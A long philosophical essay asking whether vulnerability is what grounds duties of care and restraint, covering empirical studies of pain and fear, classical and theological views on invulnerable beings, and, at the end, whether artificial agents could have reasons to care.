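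Goodin also recognised that helpers might exploit the people who depend on them. He thought this danger was greatest when someone badly needs something, can get it from only one person, and cannot stop that person from withholding it. He therefore preferred welfare payments, which people can claim by right, over charity, which a donor can refuse. Edith would be better off with a law requiring landlords to repair heating within a day than with a landlord who repairs it when he feels generous.

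### Is it really vulnerability that creates the duty?

Goodin defines vulnerability in terms of interests, so we can ask whether the duty to protect someone comes from the vulnerability or from the interest at stake. Suppose Priya sees a burglar leaving Edith's flat with stolen jewellery. Whether he goes to prison depends almost entirely on whether Priya calls the police. His interest in getting away is highly vulnerable to her choice, but she has no duty to protect it. If he slips on the ice and breaks his hip, though, she ought to call an ambulance. He is vulnerable to her in both cases, so the difference in her duty comes from what he stands to lose.

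A café owner's profits may depend on whether somebody opens a better café across the street. Her rival can harm her badly, but he has no duty to stay out of business. So being vulnerable to another person's choices isn't enough to create a duty. We also have to decide which interests people are entitled to have others protect, and Goodin's principle doesn't specify which.

But interests are not enough either. Edith has the same interest in staying warm when her boiler is working, and on those nights Priya can leave her alone. The interest gives Priya a reason to act only when Edith might freeze and Priya can prevent it. The importance of the interest explains why anyone should act at all, and vulnerability determines when someone should act and who it should be.

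A defender of vulnerability could reply that the word already covers both parts, since nobody is vulnerable unless she has something to lose. That usage is reasonable, but the burglar example then shows that some vulnerabilities create no duty, and we have to look at the interests again to find out which ones do. This supports the view that vulnerability signals claims that rest on something else.

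It also helps with the problem Cavarero and Murphy raised. Because Edith is exposed to the cold, Priya can either take her in or let her freeze. Taking her in is right because Edith has a great deal to lose by freezing, and Priya would have the same reason to do it even if she never felt the cold herself.

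## Do people who feel less pain or fear care less about others?

If Priya had never felt the cold, she might be less likely to take Edith in. She might not realise how dangerous a freezing flat is for an old woman, or might realise it and not be troubled. Researchers can test these causal claims because some people have never felt pain, a few have lost the ability to feel fear, and a pill can dull most people's pain for an hour or two.

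The strong claim is that only someone who is vulnerable can care about others or understand what harm is to them. A single clear exception would refute it. The weaker claim is that being vulnerable usually makes people care more or judge harm better, which researchers can test only by comparing groups. Most of these studies ask participants to rate how much pain someone else is in, which measures understanding, and how unpleasant it is to watch, which comes closer to measuring care. Few give participants a chance to help.

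### People born without pain

A few people are born with nerves that do not carry pain signals. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, compared twelve of them with people who feel pain normally. According to The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006), a blog post about the study, the patients did not wince or pull away when the researchers pinched them or applied heat of 50 degrees Celsius. Both groups rated from 1 to 10 how painful events such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller would be for another person. They also judged how much pain other people were in by looking at their faces. The two groups gave similar answers on both tests.

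The difference appeared when participants watched clips of accidents, including a gymnast falling from a horizontal bar and a boxer badly straining his ankle. The clips did not show the injured people's faces, and nobody cried out. The patients rated the injuries as less painful than the other participants did and found the clips less upsetting. Their ratings also varied more from person to person. Patients who scored high on a questionnaire about sharing other people's feelings gave higher ratings, but the other participants' ratings were unrelated to their scores.

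Someone who has never felt pain can learn that drilling a tooth hurts and what a grimace means, just as anyone can learn that arsenic is poisonous without trying it. But to judge how much a silent gymnast is hurting, most people probably draw on their own painful falls, and the patients had none. So having felt pain seems to help people understand harm, mainly when the victim shows no sign of it. This could matter in the mountain hut, because a dangerously cold infant may stop crying, and a rescuer who had never been cold might think it had fallen asleep.

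The patients did not seem to care less than other people. As a group, they scored about the same on the empathy questionnaire. But people don't always describe themselves accurately, and the study did not test whether the patients would help anyone. Danziger and his colleagues contrast them with the hero of Andrew Miller's novel *Ingenious Pain*, who cannot feel pain and grows up to be a skilled but unfeeling surgeon.

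Danziger later scanned the brains of thirteen such patients and thirteen other people while they watched videos of injuries and of faces in pain. *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) explains that Danziger was testing the theory that we understand another person's pain by simulating it with the brain circuits that produce our own. If so, people whose circuits had never produced pain should have had little ability to simulate it. But two regions that respond to pain, the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, became active in both groups. In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, Danziger says his team had expected a huge difference.

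The patients may have reached the same result in a different way. Those with higher empathy scores had more activity in regions along the middle of the brain that help people take someone else's perspective, a pattern Danziger did not find in the other group. He calls the patients' empathy "far from automatic" and thinks they may be relating the injuries they see to emotional pain they have felt, such as grief. If he is right, people can be moved by physical pain without ever having felt it, though they may still need to have suffered in some way.

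In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Comment peut-on comprendre une douleur que l’on a jamais éprouvée ?*, Danziger says that all of us, not only his patients, are more or less insensitive to other people's pain when we see no grimace or injury. People who treat chronic pain therefore need imagination to get past denial, which is comfortable for them but terrible for the patient.

### Dulling pain with a pill

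People who have never felt pain may have brains that developed unusually in other ways, as *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* (2017) points out. Other researchers have therefore temporarily reduced pain in people who normally feel it. In *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015) gave about half of 102 volunteers a treatment with no active drug and led them to believe it was a strong painkiller. This belief can reduce pain, partly because the body releases its own opioids. The volunteers then received electric shocks and watched another person in the room apparently receive them too.

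The fake painkiller lowered the volunteers' ratings of their own pain by 0.79 standard deviations. It also lowered their ratings of the other person's pain by 0.52 standard deviations, although the researchers had told them the other person's pain was unchanged. Watching was less unpleasant for them too. In a second experiment, 50 other volunteers took the fake painkiller, and half of them also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioids. Those who took naltrexone rated both their own pain and the other person's higher, much like people who had never received the fake painkiller.

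Later work from the same laboratory in Vienna has weakened this evidence that feeling pain and responding to other people's pain depend on some of the same processes. For *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (2022), Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and gave the fake painkiller to 45 of 90 students. It again reduced the students' own pain, but hardly changed how they rated another person's pain or how unpleasant they found it to watch. The differences were between 0.04 and 0.15 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance.

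In each round, the same students believed that another participant, who was really working with the researchers, was about to receive six painful shocks. They could prevent between one and five of the shocks by squeezing a handle hard enough. Students who had taken the fake painkiller chose to help less often when they could prevent only one shock, but the two groups did not reliably differ when they could prevent more. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that people feel a strong obligation to help when it would do a lot of good, so a change in their own sensitivity makes little difference. The students who had taken the fake painkiller also squeezed slightly less hard when they did help, but they tried just as hard as the others to win money for themselves.

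Hartmann and colleagues also report that students who felt less pain found it less unpleasant to watch the other person, and helped less. They think this explains how the fake painkiller affected helping. But a student who rates her own pain low may rate everything low, and this analysis was not in the registered plan.

Other results from Vienna are mixed. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) showed people pictures of others in pain and found that a fake painkilling gel on one part of the body did not reduce empathy in the way the theory predicted. In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) tested 35 people twice, once with naltrexone and once with a dummy pill, and told them that both pills would improve their brain scans.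 Since naltrexone blocks the body's own painkillers, the researchers expected it to make shocks hurt more and other people's pain harder to watch. Instead, the shocks hurt less and watching became less unpleasant. The two still changed together, as the theory of shared processes predicts. Participants' estimates of the other person's pain did not reliably change.

Braunstein and colleagues acknowledge that the studies with fake painkillers come from their own laboratory and have not yet been independently replicated. A laboratory in Beijing found in *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* that a placebo reduced activity in the posterior insula, a region that processes bodily sensation, while people viewed others' pain. That is encouraging for the theory, but we can't tell from this activity whether people cared less.

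Real painkillers may have a similar effect. Ohio State University's *When you take acetaminophen, you don't feel others' pain as much* (2016) describes two experiments with acetaminophen (paracetamol). In the first, 80 students drank a solution with or without 1,000 milligrams of the drug. An hour later they read eight short stories about people in pain, including a man whose father had died. Students who had taken the drug rated the pain as less severe than the others did. In the second, with 114 students, those who had taken the drug found loud bursts of noise less unpleasant and thought the noise would bother other people less too. They also thought a student was less hurt when two others left him out of an online game.

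However, acetaminophen may dull feelings in general. *A Social Analgesic?* (Mischkowski, Crocker and Way, 2019) reports that it also makes people share less in others' happiness, which is hard to explain by a loss of pain alone. Medical News Today cautions that most studies of this effect have fewer than 100 participants, so nobody yet knows whether it exists or how large it is.

More pain doesn't necessarily make people more responsive to others either. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* cites studies in which people with chronic pain had weaker responses in brain regions that process bodily sensation when they watched others in pain. Everyone who took a pill in the painkiller experiments had already experienced ordinary pain, such as toothaches and grazed knees, so an hour with less pain can't show what someone who had never felt any would be like.

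### A woman who could not feel fear

Researchers have also studied fear in a woman they call S.M. A rare disease destroyed both her amygdalae, small structures deep in the brain that help produce fear. In 2011 Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported taking her to a haunted house and a shop that sold snakes and spiders, and showing her frightening films. She was curious and excited, but not afraid.

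Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found in 1994 that S.M. had trouble recognising fear in other people's faces. In 2005 he and his colleagues discovered that she didn't look at people's eyes, where much of the evidence of fear is. When they told her to look there, she recognised fear as well as anyone, although she still couldn't feel it in situations like these. Somebody had to remind her each time. Like Danziger's patients, given the right evidence she could understand something she didn't feel, but she missed evidence that other people notice without trying.

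These experiments tested whether S.M. recognised fear, not whether she cared about frightened people. Research on psychopathy is more relevant to caring, because people with strong psychopathic traits often show both little fear and little concern for others. But the same brain differences could cause both, so their lack of fear may not be what causes their lack of concern. In 2014 Abigail Marsh and colleagues studied 19 people who had each given a kidney to a stranger. On average, the donors' right amygdalae were larger than those of 20 other people and responded more strongly to frightened faces. Sensitivity to other people's fear may therefore be linked to unusual generosity. The donors also went through with an operation that would frighten many people, which suggests that someone can be sensitive to others' fear without giving in to their own.

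### Having been through it

If vulnerability makes people care, we might expect those who have suffered most to care most. Daniel Lim and David DeSteno found some support for this in "Suffering and Compassion" (2016). They asked people how severe the hardships in their lives had been, such as illness, violence and bereavement. People who reported more severe hardship also reported more empathy, and those with more empathy tended to feel more compassion. The more compassionate participants were more likely to give money to charity or help a stranger in the laboratory. Because hardship wasn't randomly assigned, we can't tell whether it made people more compassionate. Compassionate people may also remember their hardships differently.

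"Having 'Been There' Doesn't Mean I Care" (2015), by Rachel Ruttan, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loran Nordgren, found that people who had been through a hardship could be less compassionate towards someone who failed to cope with it. In one study, people who had signed up to jump into Lake Michigan in March read about a man who had planned to jump but lost his nerve. Those who read the story a week after their own jump had less compassion for him than those who read it beforehand. In another study, people who had been unemployed and had found work again were harsher than others towards an unemployed man who ended up selling drugs. Former victims of bullying were also harsher than others towards a bullied teenager who lashed out, but they thought more highly of one who coped.

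Ruttan and her colleagues traced this to how difficult people thought the ordeal was. People who have endured an ordeal tend to forget how bad it felt, and they know it can be overcome. Most of us don't expect this. When the researchers asked 112 people which of two teachers would be kinder to a bullied pupil who was struggling, 99 chose the teacher who had once been bullied.

The two findings are compatible, since Lim and DeSteno asked about hardship of every kind, while Ruttan and her colleagues studied how people judge someone who is failing to cope with an ordeal they have been through themselves. Together they give reason to doubt that having suffered a harm reliably helps people understand it in others. For example, a man who recovered quickly from depression may understand his sister's depression less well than a friend who has never had it but listens to her.

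### Reminders of death

Psychologists can't compare mortal people with immortal ones, but they can remind some people of death and not others. Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed terror management theory in the 1980s to predict the effects of these reminders. They think people cope with knowing that they will die by believing that they belong to something valuable that will outlast them, such as a nation or a religion. If so, a reminder of death should make people hold those beliefs more strongly, and treat people who share them better than people who threaten them.

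According to this theory, thinking about death can make people kinder or harsher. In a 2002 study, the psychologist Eva Jonas and colleagues found that passers-by in front of a funeral home thought better of charities than people a few blocks away did. In a second experiment, Americans who had been thinking about death gave more to an American charity, but not to one that worked abroad. In a 1989 experiment with 22 judges in Arizona, those who had answered questions about their own death set bail at an average of $455 for a woman accused of prostitution, compared with $50 among the other judges.

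In 2010 Brian Burke, Andy Martens and Erik Faucher combined 277 such experiments and found an average correlation of 0.35 between reminders of death and the predicted responses, which is large for social psychology. But many of those experiments were small, and journals are more likely to publish experiments that find the predicted effect. In 2022 Richard Klein and colleagues published Many Labs 4, in which 17 laboratories repeated a well-known 1994 experiment with 1,550 participants. The participants wrote about either their own death or watching television, then rated the writers of two essays, one praising the United States and one criticising it. Thinking about death should have made them favour the writer who praised the country. Many Labs 4 found no such effect, even in laboratories that had advice from the original researchers.

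Armand Chatard and colleagues objected that the project had not kept to its own minimum sample size for each laboratory, and they found the effect when they enforced that minimum. Julia Haaf and colleagues then analysed the data in many ways and mostly found evidence against the effect. The failure to replicate one experiment makes the 2010 average look too high, though it doesn't refute the other 276. I would not base any view about mortality and care on studies of these reminders. Even if the original findings are all correct, they show that thinking about death makes people more loyal, and loyal people may be generous to their neighbours but cruel to outsiders.

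### Still vulnerable

People who feel no pain are in more danger than everyone else, because they may not notice a burn or a broken bone. Scientific American's *MIND on Pain* describes a boy in Pakistan who entertained people by sticking knives in his arms and leaping out of trees. He died jumping off a roof. S.M. had faced attackers with a knife and with a gun, and she was slow to avoid dangerous situations. Pain and fear warn people of harm, and people who lack those warnings can still be harmed just as easily.

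Danziger's patients show that a person need not have felt physical pain to recognise it in others or be moved by it. But they can still be hurt in other ways. They were once infants whom other people had to feed, and they can lose their jobs, friends and parents. Studying them therefore can't show whether a being that nothing had ever been able to hurt would care about anyone, and no experiment on human beings could, because all of us can be hurt.

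A larger experiment also couldn't establish what people owe one another. If one of Danziger's patients is standing beside the mat when the gymnast falls, he has the same duty to help her as anyone else in the gym. If he knows he tends to underestimate other people's pain, he should ask her how much it hurts before deciding that she is fine.

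## Could a being that cannot be harmed have reason to hold back?

We cannot run an experiment on a person who has always been immune to harm, but philosophers have imagined such beings for more than two thousand years. Most of these beings are safe from only one kind of harm. An invisible thief can still catch a fever, and a sage whom nothing upsets can still drown. So we need to ask in each case what the being is safe from, and whether its reason for restraint depended on that danger.

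### The ring of Gyges

In *The Republic*, Plato has his brother Glaucon present a theory of justice much like the one Hobbes later defended. Glaucon says that doing injustice is naturally good and suffering it is bad, but that the harm of suffering it outweighs the benefit of doing it. People who have experienced both, and can't do injustice without also suffering it, agree to give up both.

To show that people keep this agreement only because they have to, Glaucon tells a story in *The Republic* about a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible when he turns its setting inwards. The shepherd gets himself chosen as a messenger to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon thinks that a just man with such a ring would do the same. If one did not, Glaucon says, onlookers would privately consider him "a most wretched idiot" and praise him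 in public only because they feared suffering injustice themselves.

The ring protects the shepherd from punishment but not from every harm, and Glaucon is predicting what people would do if they didn't fear punishment. Even if he is right, his prediction concerns what motivates people, not whether they have reason to hold back. Killing the king harms him just as much when nobody sees who did it. To conclude that the shepherd had no reason to spare him, Glaucon has to assume that people have a reason to be just only if justice benefits them.

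Plato answers this assumption indirectly, by arguing that justice is a kind of order in the soul, in which reason governs anger and appetite, so the shepherd has harmed himself even if nobody catches him. Plato concludes in Book 10 that justice is best for the soul with or without the ring. But this argument only addresses someone who can't be caught but can still be harmed. Plato thought the soul was immortal, but that injustice still made it worse. If nothing a being did could make its soul worse, Plato's argument would give it no reason to be just, and he would have to appeal to what the king stood to lose.

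### Gods who return deposits

Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that the gods, whom he considers happier than anyone else, would have no use for most virtues. It would be absurd for them to make contracts and return deposits. They have no dangers to face bravely, nobody to give money to, and no bad appetites to control. But they are alive and can't be asleep, so he concludes that they contemplate.

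These virtues depend on different things. Courage and temperance are largely ways of dealing with one's own fears and appetites, so a being without any has no occasion for them. But if a widow left her savings with a god for safekeeping, it would not be absurd for him to return them. He doesn't need the money and nobody could punish him for keeping it, but she needs it back. Contracts among gods seem absurd because none of them could lose anything if another broke his word.

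Aristotle could answer that human affairs are too trivial for a god to bother with. But he also says that human philosophers choose to act virtuously because they live among other people, even though they don't need money or power to contemplate and may even find them a hindrance. A god who lived among people would seem to have the same reason to act virtuously.

### Too strong for revenge

The Stoic philosopher Seneca wrote *On Clemency* for the emperor Nero, who was about eighteen. Seneca tells him that his role on earth is a god's, since he decides who lives and who dies. He defines mercy as holding back from revenge when one has the power to take it, so only the stronger party can be merciful. He argues that revenge either compensates the injured person or makes him safer. A prince needs it for neither purpose, because he is rich and everyone already knows how powerful he is. Forgiving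 is riskier for an ordinary citizen, because people may think he is weak.

Seneca could have taken this argument further. Invulnerability removes reasons for harming people as well as reasons for sparing them. If no neighbour could kill Hobbes's farmer, the farmer would lose his reason for attacking first, and if he didn't need food either, he would have no reason to steal.

But having no reason to hurt someone is different from having a reason not to. Seneca himself mentions a rich Roman who threw slaves who offended him into his fishpond for the lampreys to eat. The slaves were hardly a threat to him. A prince with nothing to fear might also flood a village because he wanted a lake there, even if he had nothing against the villagers.

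Perhaps for this reason, Seneca also tells Nero that he isn't safe at all. A slave, a snake or an arrow can kill a king, and every execution makes enemies of the victim's parents, children and friends. Seneca says that Augustus kept punishing conspirators and new ones kept appearing, until his wife Livia advised him to try pardoning one. He did, and according to Seneca nobody plotted against him again. This was sensible advice for a ruler with enemies, but it would give a ruler whom nobody could kill no reason to be merciful. The advice did not restrain Nero either, although his enemies could kill him. He had his mother murdered in 59 and ordered Seneca to commit suicide in 65.

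Seneca gives a better reason in his description of the Stoic sage, who helps other people because they need it and because he was born to be useful to them. The sage feels no pity, which Seneca considers a weakness of mind, like having eyes that water at the sight of someone else's sore eyes. He still rescues the shipwrecked sailor, takes in the exile, gives money to the poor and buries the criminal, all without changing his expression. Seneca thinks the sage's calm makes him better at helping, since grief makes people bad at planning. The sage could drown as easily as the sailor, but as a Stoic he would not count drowning as a real harm, because he thinks only vice can make his life worse.

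Nietzsche traces mercy to strength in the Second Essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887). He argues that communities punish harshly while a single crime can endanger them, and become milder as they grow stronger. A creditor likewise becomes more humane as he gets richer, until his wealth is measured by the losses he can bear without suffering. Nietzsche imagines people so sure of their power that they let wrongdoers go free and ask, "What do my parasites matter to me?" He calls this grace, the privilege of the strongest.

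Nietzsche is explaining what causes mercy, and the mercy he describes is restraint without care. The wrongdoer goes free because he doesn't matter, so he has little protection if his rulers change their minds. A few pages earlier, Nietzsche says that Homer's gods enjoyed the Trojan War as a festival performance. They had no more to fear from human beings than his imaginary society has from its parasites, but they used their safety to watch people kill each other.

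Nietzsche's historical claim is also doubtful. The United States has been the most powerful country in the world for decades, yet it imprisons a larger share of its people than almost any other country. Nietzsche could reply that mercy depends on how secure people feel, and that many Americans fear crime. That would save his claim that fear makes people punish, but it wouldn't show that people without fear would be merciful.

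### A will that needs no commands

Immanuel Kant explained how a being could have a reason to act well without having to restrain itself. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he says that a holy will, such as God's, wants only what reason supports. Words like "ought" don't apply to it, because we use them for beings that might do something else. A woman who would never think of reading her sister's diary doesn't need a rule against it, but she has the same reason not to read it as her nosy brother does.

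For Kant, the reason to leave the sister's diary unread is that she is a rational person with her own aims, and nobody may treat such a person merely as a means. This reason doesn't depend on what she could do to someone who read it.

A being that cannot be harmed need not have a holy will. The woman in the hut could be immune to harm and still be lazy, vain, or curious about what happens to an infant that nobody feeds. On Kant's account, she would then be subject to moral commands like everyone else, because commands are necessary for any being that can be tempted, even one that cannot be harmed.

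Some critics, including Harris (1997) in *Dignity and Vulnerability*, think that Kant's ethics has no room for vulnerability. Formosa, in *The role of vulnerability in Kantian ethics*, replies that the basic moral law is the same for all rational beings, but that their duties depend on what can damage their ability to reason and act. Kant said that if we could slip out of one body and into another, as we move from one country to another, we could do as we liked with our bodies. Formosa infers that beings who could do this would have no duty not to sell their organs. If alcohol couldn't cloud their minds, they would have no duty to avoid getting drunk. And if they came into existence perfectly rational, they would have no duty to improve themselves.

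All of these are duties to oneself. The duties not to assault, rob or deceive other people don't disappear so easily, because Formosa bases them mainly on whether the other person could consent. He also gives an example of someone wronging people who do consent. After a flood cuts off a town, the owner of its only food shop charges a thousand times his usual prices. His customers agree to pay because they would otherwise starve. The owner would be exploiting them just as much if he never needed to eat.

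The duty to help is harder for Kant to extend to such a being. In the *Groundwork* he imagines a prosperous man who leaves other people alone but refuses to help them. Kant argues that this man can't want everyone to behave this way, since he may need help himself one day. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a strong man might think he would gain if everyone did. Barbara Herman, whom Formosa quotes, says that human beings can't escape their dependence on one another. But she accepts that "angels" (rational beings who need nothing) would fall outside our "community of mutual aid", to which people belong because they can receive help as well as give it.

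If Kant had no other argument, an angel could fly past the hut without doing wrong. Formosa relies instead on Kant's principle that we must treat people as ends, which makes their aims matter to anyone who can help them. This argument seems to apply to angels too, because it depends on the needs of the person being helped and would hold even if the helper could never need anything in return. It is weaker for infants, who aren't yet rational. Formosa assumes that Kant's principle protects all human beings but leaves others to defend that assumption.

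Bagnoli gives vulnerability a deeper role in Kantian ethics, arguing that our limited time, bodily needs and openness to other people's influence shape practical reasoning from the start. If she is right, a being without any of these limits would not deliberate as we do. But deliberation is how we work out what to do, and a being that never had to work it out could still treat the infant rightly or wrongly.

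### A God who cannot suffer

Most medieval theologians believed that God is impassible, which means that nothing can affect him or make him suffer. This made it hard to explain why the Bible calls him merciful. Anselm of Canterbury answered in his *Proslogion*, written around 1078, that we feel the effects of God's mercy but God does not feel the emotion. Thomas Aquinas agreed in his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, which says that it belongs to God to relieve another's misery but not to be sad about it.

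Aquinas also asks why people pity each other. He says they grieve over someone's misfortune when they regard it as their own, either because they love that person or because the same thing could happen to them. He observes that old and weak people pity more readily than people who feel too fortunate and powerful to come to harm. Aquinas therefore accepts that vulnerability can make people care, but he thinks love can also make them care without it, and that God pities us through love alone.

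Jonas did not believe such a God could care about anyone. The Nazis had murdered his mother at Auschwitz. In "The Concept of God after Auschwitz" (1968), reprinted in Darwin's Jews' *Hans Jonas*, he tells what he calls a tentative myth. For reasons we can't know, God gave himself over completely to a world governed by chance and kept no power to direct it. When living things appeared, their feelings and struggles enriched him. Then human beings arrived, able to choose between good and evil, and God's fate came to depend on what they did.

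Jonas blames Greek philosophy for the idea that God can't suffer. In the Bible, he notes, God grieves over human beings and regrets having made them. He also argues that a God who has any relation to the world, even just by knowing about it, is affected by what happens there. Finally, he argues that if God had secured everything he cared about, the world would be perfect. Since it isn't, either there is no God or he has left some of what he cares about to others, and so has something to lose.

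A follower of Aquinas can answer that a relation between two things can change when only one of them does. When a boy outgrows his father, the father becomes the shorter of the two without changing, and God's relation to the world could be similarly one-sided. This answer makes sense for knowledge but is less satisfying for care. If God would be in exactly the same state whether the infant in the hut lived or froze, it is hard to see what his concern consists of beyond any help he gives. Aquinas would say that it consists of willing the infant's good, and that grieving as well would not help the infant.

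Jonas offers two further reasons for giving up the belief that God is all-powerful. The first is that power needs something to act on, and that whatever exists limits the power of everything else. This is weak, since a thing that exists only as long as God allows it hardly limits him. His second, more serious argument is that after Auschwitz nobody can understand how a completely good God could also be all-powerful. But this argument is about why God did not stop the murders. It doesn't show that a God who could have stopped them would have had to be vulnerable in order to care about the victims.

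Jonas's myth even suggests the opposite. Nothing could hurt God until he gave up his power, so vulnerability can't have been what led him to give it up. The immortal mother was in a similar position before she had her son. Darwin's Jews gives Jonas's only explanation for God's choice, that he may have acted out of love, inscrutable wisdom or some other motive. Once Jonas's God has made the world, he no longer shows restraint, because he has no power left to hold back. Jonas also mentions a milder view, on which God could take his power back whenever he liked and so would be showing restraint all the time.

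Christians have disagreed about whether a God who can suffer would be more help than one who cannot. Dietrich Bonhoeffer wrote from a Nazi prison in 1944 that only a suffering God could help. Karl Rahner later said that it did nothing to get him out of his mess if God was in the same mess. Bonhoeffer seems to have valued God's company in suffering. Rahner seems to have hoped for rescue from it, which is what the infant in the hut needs first.

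The American Jesuit James Keenan thinks that only the vulnerable respond well to people in need. He takes vulnerability to mean being open and responsive to others, and says that we are "vulnerable as God is vulnerable". He compares invulnerable people to the priest and the Levite who walk past the wounded man in the parable of the Good Samaritan. But the night before his murder in 1968, Martin Luther King suggested that the two may have been afraid, because the road was dangerous and the robbers might still have been nearby. If King was right, a traveller the robbers couldn't hurt would have been more likely to stop.

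Keenan also says that nobody wants help from the invulnerable because they would be condescending, which is a fair warning about how they might help. Seneca had a similar worry. He wanted the sage to give without shrinking from people's touch, as if handing over something that belonged to everyone.

### Reason, motive and knowledge

Glaucon's compromise, Plato's ordered soul, Livia's advice and Kant's prosperous man all give the agent a reason for restraint because she could be worse off without it, so they give no reason to a being that cannot be worse off. But the widow's need for her savings and the starving customers' need for food give the same reason to anyone who holds the money or owns the shop. A sceptic who denies that other people's needs ever give us reasons must also accept that an ordinary thief who is sure to get away with it has no reason to stop, so the sceptic's doubt isn't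 about invulnerable beings in particular.

Bernard Williams argued in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979) that a person has a reason to do something only if it is connected to something she already wants or cares about. On this view, an unharmable being who cared about nobody would have no reason to spare anyone, and neither would a vulnerable person who cared about nobody and had nothing to fear. If Williams is right, whether an unharmable being has reason to hold back depends on what it wants or cares about.

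A being that cannot be harmed can't be motivated by fear. *A Respect-Based Approach to Vulnerability* (2026) instead proposes respect as the emotion through which people recognise others' vulnerability and are moved to care. But Kant thought that a holy being would not feel respect for the moral law, because it has no selfish wishes for the law to humble. Without fear or respect, such a being would need to want something for its own sake, such as the infant's survival. Unless it could always save the infant, its caring would then make it vulnerable, as the immortal mother was through her son.

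The agent's own vulnerability matters most for knowing what harm is. Jonas's mathematical god did not notice that a cat was alive. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that a God who knows everything must grasp every creature's experience, including its pain, as the creature has it. If she is right, it is hard to see how an all-knowing God could be untouched by suffering.

Restraint requires much less knowledge than that. The people born without pain misjudged others' pain mainly when the injured person showed no distress. A being that had never suffered at all might make this mistake more often, above all with infants and animals, who can't explain what is wrong. It would therefore have a reason to be more careful than we are, and to leave a wide margin of safety when it was unsure how much something hurt.

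### Would anyone ever be invulnerable?

A being that cannot be harmed may never exist. Coeckelbergh (2011), in *Vulnerable Cyborgs*, argues that technology could not make human beings invulnerable. He is responding to transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome ageing, disease and other human limits. Some expect people to transfer their minds to computers one day.

Coeckelbergh replies that a mind would still need some kind of body, and anything made of parts can break apart. New protections also bring new dangers, as when antibiotics lead to resistant bacteria. Enhanced people would know about these dangers and could dread them. They would depend on one another, so they could hurt one another. And as long as they valued anything outside themselves, they could lose it. Engineers could remove this last vulnerability only by making people who cared about nothing external, and Coeckelbergh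 doubts that anyone who engages with the world could be like that. He concludes that only a completely isolated being would be invulnerable, and that such a being could not have created the world, because that would relate it to something else.

Coeckelbergh's conclusion about isolation is too strong. A being can relate to something without depending on it, and Aquinas's God is supposed to act on the world without the world acting on him. People around the world now live more than twice as long on average as they did in 1900, so medicine has made them less vulnerable overall, even if, as Coeckelbergh suggests, at least one new disease appears for every one it overcomes. But his main point seems right about human beings, since enhanced people would still have plenty to lose.

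This gives little comfort to anyone at their mercy. People can be vulnerable to many things without being vulnerable to the person in front of them, and only vulnerability to that person makes it dangerous to attack him. At the battle of Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with artillery and machine guns killed some 10,000 men in a few hours and lost about fifty of its own, though its soldiers could still die of typhoid. Coeckelbergh compares enhanced people to Achilles, who killed Hector before dying from an arrow in the heel, the only part of him that a weapon could wound.

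## Would artificial agents care more if they had something to lose?

A computer program can come closer to being invulnerable than any enhanced person. Its owners can keep copies in several countries and restore it if a fire destroys one of them, and it never goes hungry. Some philosophers think such a program could not care about anyone. Some researchers want to build artificial agents that can wear out, break down or run out of energy, hoping the agents would learn to care for others as well as for themselves.

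### Purposes of its own

Jonas's torpedo is a goal-seeking machine and not a value-generating one, to use the terms of Di Paolo's review of *The Phenomenon of Life*. The same is true of a robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger, because somebody else gave it that goal.

Di Paolo leaves open whether a machine would need a metabolism to have purposes of its own. He thinks the answer depends on whether everything an animal values, including the care of its young, derives from keeping itself alive, a question Jonas never settled. If a mother cat's concern for her kittens is ultimately part of her own struggle to live, a machine without such a struggle may be unable to care about others. If it isn't, a machine might be able to care about others without having to struggle to live.

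In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) asks what could make a robot's dealings with the world meaningful for the robot itself. In an earlier simulation, from 2000, he evolved robots that steered towards lights while keeping the activity of their artificial neurons within certain limits. When he swapped their left and right sensors, they drove away from the lights and their neural activity went outside the limits, which triggered changes in the connections between neurons. Eventually some of the robots approached lights again, although they had never experienced swapped sensors before. This resembles a bacterium's ability to respond when things go wrong. But a robot that never found another light would have come to no harm, and its neurons had limits only because Di Paolo had set them.

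### Machines that feel nothing

Véliz (2021) argues for a different requirement in *Moral zombies*. She thinks a moral agent must be sentient, meaning at least able to feel pleasure and pain. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a human being that behaves in the same way but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, break promises and apologise without feeling pleasure or guilt. Véliz thinks such a creature could do good and harm, as a hurricane can do harm, but could not be a moral agent, and that the same is true of algorithms.

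Véliz argues that moral agents act for moral reasons, that a reason has to matter to the agent, and that nothing matters to a being that feels nothing. Suppose a zombie is standing on a woman's foot and moves when she says that it hurts. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to her reason, since it has no idea what pain is like. For a machine without feelings, she writes, values are only "items on a list", perhaps with a number beside each to show its weight.

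Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had defended the opposite view, which they called "mind-less morality", in 2004. They hold that an artificial agent is morally accountable for an action if it is the source of the resulting good or evil, regardless of what goes on inside it. They reserve the word "responsible" for agents that also have the right intentions. A functionalist, who thinks that being a moral agent depends on how something works and not on what it feels, can apply this to restraint. On this view, a machine only needs to be sensitive to reasons in order to hold back, and it is sensitive to reasons if it gets off people's feet when they tell it that it is hurting them, stays put when moving would crush a child, and changes its behaviour when somebody points out a mistake.

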